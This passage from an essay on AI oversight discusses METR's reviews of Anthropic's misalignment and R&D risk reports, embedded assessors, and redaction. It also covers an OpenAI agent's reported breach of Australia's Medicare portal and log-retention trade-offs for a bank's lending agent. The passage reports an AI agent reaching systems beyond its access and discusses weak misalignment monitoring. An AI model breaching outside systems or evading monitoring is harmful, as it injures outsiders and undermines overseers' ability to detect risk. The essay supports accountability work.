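Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's later claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

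Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the conclusion on eight narrower claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, given how Anthropic trained and tested the models. A third is that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

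Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. In a safety case, this would be an argument from inability, which gets weaker as models become more capable.

They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This objection is serious even for a reader who accepts the verdict, because if Anthropic's methods would have given a similar result for a dangerous model, the result is weak evidence that these models were safe.

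The internal report contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't change the overall verdict, but monitoring will matter more once models could cause a catastrophe.

Another part of the same report shows a similar gap. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

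METR had access to the private report and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In both cases, the public version was more reassuring than the private one. But two passages from one company's report can't establish a pattern, and redaction doesn't always hide anything important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where it noted otherwise, METR said the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

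### Assessors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies for longer periods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
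| Scope | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact set categories of sensitive information, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic can't veto its findings | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

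Anthropic's terms seem to give METR broader access, but Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI benefits from using four organisations because one may notice what another missed. However, its right to request publication delays could be harmful if a critical report came out after OpenAI had replaced the model.

A longer assessment at Anthropic shows how much a right to redact can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, until late October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though Bot Mutiny reports that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

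Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe. Readers therefore know that key measurements are missing, but can't check the central estimate without them.

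The company can also change the scope midway through, as Anthropic did when it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached any conclusion, so the public doesn't know what the check would have found.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. The dropped check supports the point about authority. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

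However, METR took no payment for the assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. An assessor trying to please its host would probably have kept quiet about the offer and the dropped check. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but examiners' powers come from law, so a bank can't cancel an inspection it dislikes. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

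Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that even a fully independent assessor has no agreed standard to apply, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra argues that such standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgments. For a question like this, published evidence would let other researchers find mistakes in the method as well as in the result.

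Graded assurance would at least show readers how much an assessor could have found. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, which the auditing non-profit AVERI promotes. They recommend the first as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The October review, based on one company document, would rank low on such a scale, and the eleven-week assessment would rank higher. If the level had appeared on the first page of each, readers would have been less likely to assume that "METR agrees" meant the same thing in both.

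### The Medicare portal

When a developer's agent harms an outsider, the developer usually has the most detailed record of what happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government wasn't told until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

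A delay like this can happen because a company keeps a finding to itself or because nobody has read the relevant log. Full records help in the second case only if someone searches them, and they don't help the victim in either case until the company shares them. Three months is also long enough for the victim to have deleted its own server logs, which may be the only independent evidence of what the agent did.

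The bank could protect its partners by agreeing in advance to notify them within, say, three days of finding that its agent had misused their systems. It should include the relevant log entries so that the credit bureau, for example, could compare them with its own records before those records were deleted.

### Reasons to keep less

The argument for keeping less applies mostly to the decision log. An AI-SBOM rarely contains personal data and takes up little space, so the bank has no good reason to delete old versions. The red-team pack uses invented applicants, although access to its attacks should be restricted.

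The log describes real people, often in more detail than the bank needs. A payslip can reveal sick pay or trade-union dues as well as income. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than they need it. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than the AI Act's maximum for breaking its main duties, so the bank can't treat keeping everything as the safe option.

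Logs also attract thieves because they hold information from many systems in one place. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' conversations.

Sharing records with an assessor gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models, and in May attackers probed its systems. They tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses. Letting assessors read the bank's most sensitive records on the bank's own computers would be safer than sending copies.

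Companies can also legitimately protect some secrets, but commercially sensitive information is often the best evidence, as METR found at Anthropic. Details of attacks raise a different problem, because a transcript of a successful attack on the lending agent would show readers how to commit fraud. The bank could show the transcript to its supervisor immediately and publish a description after fixing the weakness, but other lenders might still have the same one.

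Lawsuits can expose records to readers nobody planned for. In May 2025, the US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, most of them written by people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

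Staff can also become less candid when they expect disclosure. The Alabama subpoena asked OpenAI to identify employees who had raised safety concerns. An engineer who expects lawyers to read a red-team report might leave out doubts, which would make the report less useful.

Storage cost is a weaker argument, at least for a lender. If each application produces 2 megabytes of documents and 0.1 megabytes of log entries, the lending agent would generate about 105 gigabytes a month. At €0.02 per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping five years of records would cost about €126 a month. Reading the records costs much more. A company whose agents write code all day may also produce far more data for each task.

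### What the remedies cost

Most ways of protecting the log also make it less useful as evidence. The table applies five of them to the March refusal, which the agent based on the wrong income.

| Remedy | What the bank could still establish | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Log only metadata, such as times, tool names and versions | The agent called the calculator before refusing | The wrong income, and any way to find other applicants with the same problem |
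| Encrypt sensitive fields | Everything, if someone with the key looks | Quick searches across all refusals |
| Delete the applicant's key after two years | An entry existed and nobody has changed it | The contents of the entry |
| Delete payslips after one year and keep the figures | The income on the form differed from the one the agent used | Which of the two was right |
| Keep a random 2% of old runs | Roughly how common an error was | What happened to most individual applicants |

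Logging only metadata is the easiest way to protect the data, but it weakens the evidence the most. Adding a hash of each income would let the bank check a figure later, but it wouldn't keep the figure secret. There are only about 10,000 whole-euro incomes below €10,000 a month, so a thief could hash all of them in a fraction of a second and look for a match. Combining each figure with a secret key before hashing prevents this, but the bank then has to protect the key.

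Encrypting individual fields preserves much more. Engineers could see the order and timing of tool calls without seeing anyone's income, while a complaint handler could unlock one applicant's record. But the bank would have to decrypt every refusal from March to find everyone affected by the same error. It should log any search like that and require two people to approve it.

If the bank erased an old entry from a tamper-evident log, an auditor could no longer verify the log's hash chain in the usual way. The bank can avoid this by encrypting each applicant's data with a separate key and computing the hashes from the encrypted version. When the retention period ends, it deletes the key. The data becomes unreadable in the log and in every backup, but an auditor can still verify the chain. This works only if nobody has kept another copy of the key or the original data. Once the key is gone,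 the bank can't recover the data if a regulator asks about the case a month later.

Under tiered retention, the bank keeps different parts of the record for different periods. It might keep payslips for a year, the figures and policy versions for five, and monthly totals after that, unless financial services law requires longer. It could also keep the random sample for long-term research. The sample would be good enough for measuring common errors but unreliable for finding rare ones. If a fault affected one application in 1,000, or about 50 a month, a 2% sample of one month's runs would miss every case about 36% of the time.

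A legal hold suspends deletion when a lawsuit or investigation is likely. If one applicant complains, the bank could keep only her key and the records needed for comparison. A claim that the agent discriminates against a whole group could require the bank to keep the records of every refusal for years, including those of people who would prefer to have them deleted. Someone outside the lending department should decide when a hold starts and ends, because lending staff might want an embarrassing record to expire.

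Minimisation can also hide discrimination. If the bank never records applicants' ethnicity, nobody can steal that information from it, but the bank can't directly compare refusal rates between ethnic groups. It could ask volunteers for their ethnicity and store the answers separately, though people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

For the lending agent, the best compromise is probably to keep the arguments of every tool call, encrypt them with a separate key for each applicant, and delete payslips sooner than the figures taken from them. Any complaint should stop the deletion of that applicant's payslip. Under these rules, the bank could still have explained the March refusal, as long as the applicant complained within the year.

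### Checking as a performance

Both sides assume that somebody will use the records. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, questioned this assumption in *The Audit Society* (1997). Power studied how auditing spread in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s from company accounts to public services such as hospitals and universities. He argued that checking could become a ritual that reassures people more reliably than it informs them.

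Auditors can't observe most of an organisation's work directly, so they examine its systems for controlling that work. This gives the organisation a reason to build systems that are easy to audit. Sometimes these systems have little connection with the real work, which Power calls "decoupling". In other cases the demands of the audit change the work itself, as when teachers concentrate on whatever inspectors measure. Power calls this "colonisation". When an audited organisation fails, people usually call for more audits and seldom ask whether auditing could have prevented the failure.

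In a ritual check of the lending agent, an auditor might confirm that every refusal in March had a stated reason, that every hash matched and that the board received a report. The refusal based on the wrong income would pass all three tests. Adding more fields to the log wouldn't help if the auditor only checked that each one had an entry.

Power's argument explains how audits go wrong better than it predicts which ones will. Some checks do change what people know or do, as the fourth Anthropic incident and the bank's September red-team exercise show. Power didn't propose abolishing audits, either. A director can usefully ask whether a check has ever led the bank to delay a release, change the agent or pay an applicant compensation. If it never has, the check is a ritual unless the agent is remarkably good.

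A dispute over the compliance start-up Delve raises the more basic question of whether the evidence was real. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for certificates and reports such as SOC 2. In March 2026, an anonymous Substack post accused it of giving customers fabricated evidence, including records of board meetings and tests that never happened. TechCrunch reported that the post also alleged that Delve drafted auditors' conclusions before any independent review.

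Delve denied the allegations and called the post misleading. It said that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, that customers can choose their own auditor, and that the supposedly fabricated evidence consisted of templates to help customers document their processes. Many compliance companies offer templates, so finding identical wording in two customers' files wouldn't prove that either had lied. A more informative check would be to pick some of the meetings and tests at random and look for traces that the template didn't create, such as calendar entries, server logs and attendees' recollections.

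The bank can test its own auditors in a similar way. With the board's approval, it could put a few false records among the real ones, such as an approval by an officer who was on leave that day. If the auditors accepted all the false records, the bank would know that a clean audit was weak evidence that its records were accurate.

### Comparing levels of access

An experiment could show how much outside assessors gain from greater access. A developer would prepare one system with 20 known faults, some in the agent and some in the records or the way staff used them. Four groups of assessors would then assess it. The first would receive only the published summary, the second the redacted report, and the third the full report and raw records. The fourth would receive the same material as the third, and could also use the system and interview staff. Each group would list the faults it found,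 judge whether the system was safe enough for its stated use, and say how confident it was.

The organisers would also record the money and staff time spent at each level, and how much personal or secret information the assessors saw. If the group with the redacted report reached the same verdict as the group with full access, and found nearly as many serious faults, companies would have a good argument for disclosing less. If the group with the redacted report was equally confident but wrong, redacted reports would be worse than useless, because they would give readers false assurance. Each level would need several teams, since one unusually good team could distort the result.

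Companies can start with a simpler version, in which an assessor would write a verdict from the public report and seal it before reading the private one and writing a second. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that this is practical, because Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. Publishing both verdicts would show how much the redactions mattered without revealing what they covered.

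The bank could decide what to retain in the same way, by repeating the blind reconstruction exercise with several versions of the log, including a full one, one with only metadata and one without payslips. If investigators identified a misread payslip in 18 of 20 cases with the full log and in 17 without the payslips, the bank could justify deleting payslips early. If they identified it in only three cases without the payslips, the bank would have a strong reason to keep them longer, which it could show to its data-protection regulator.
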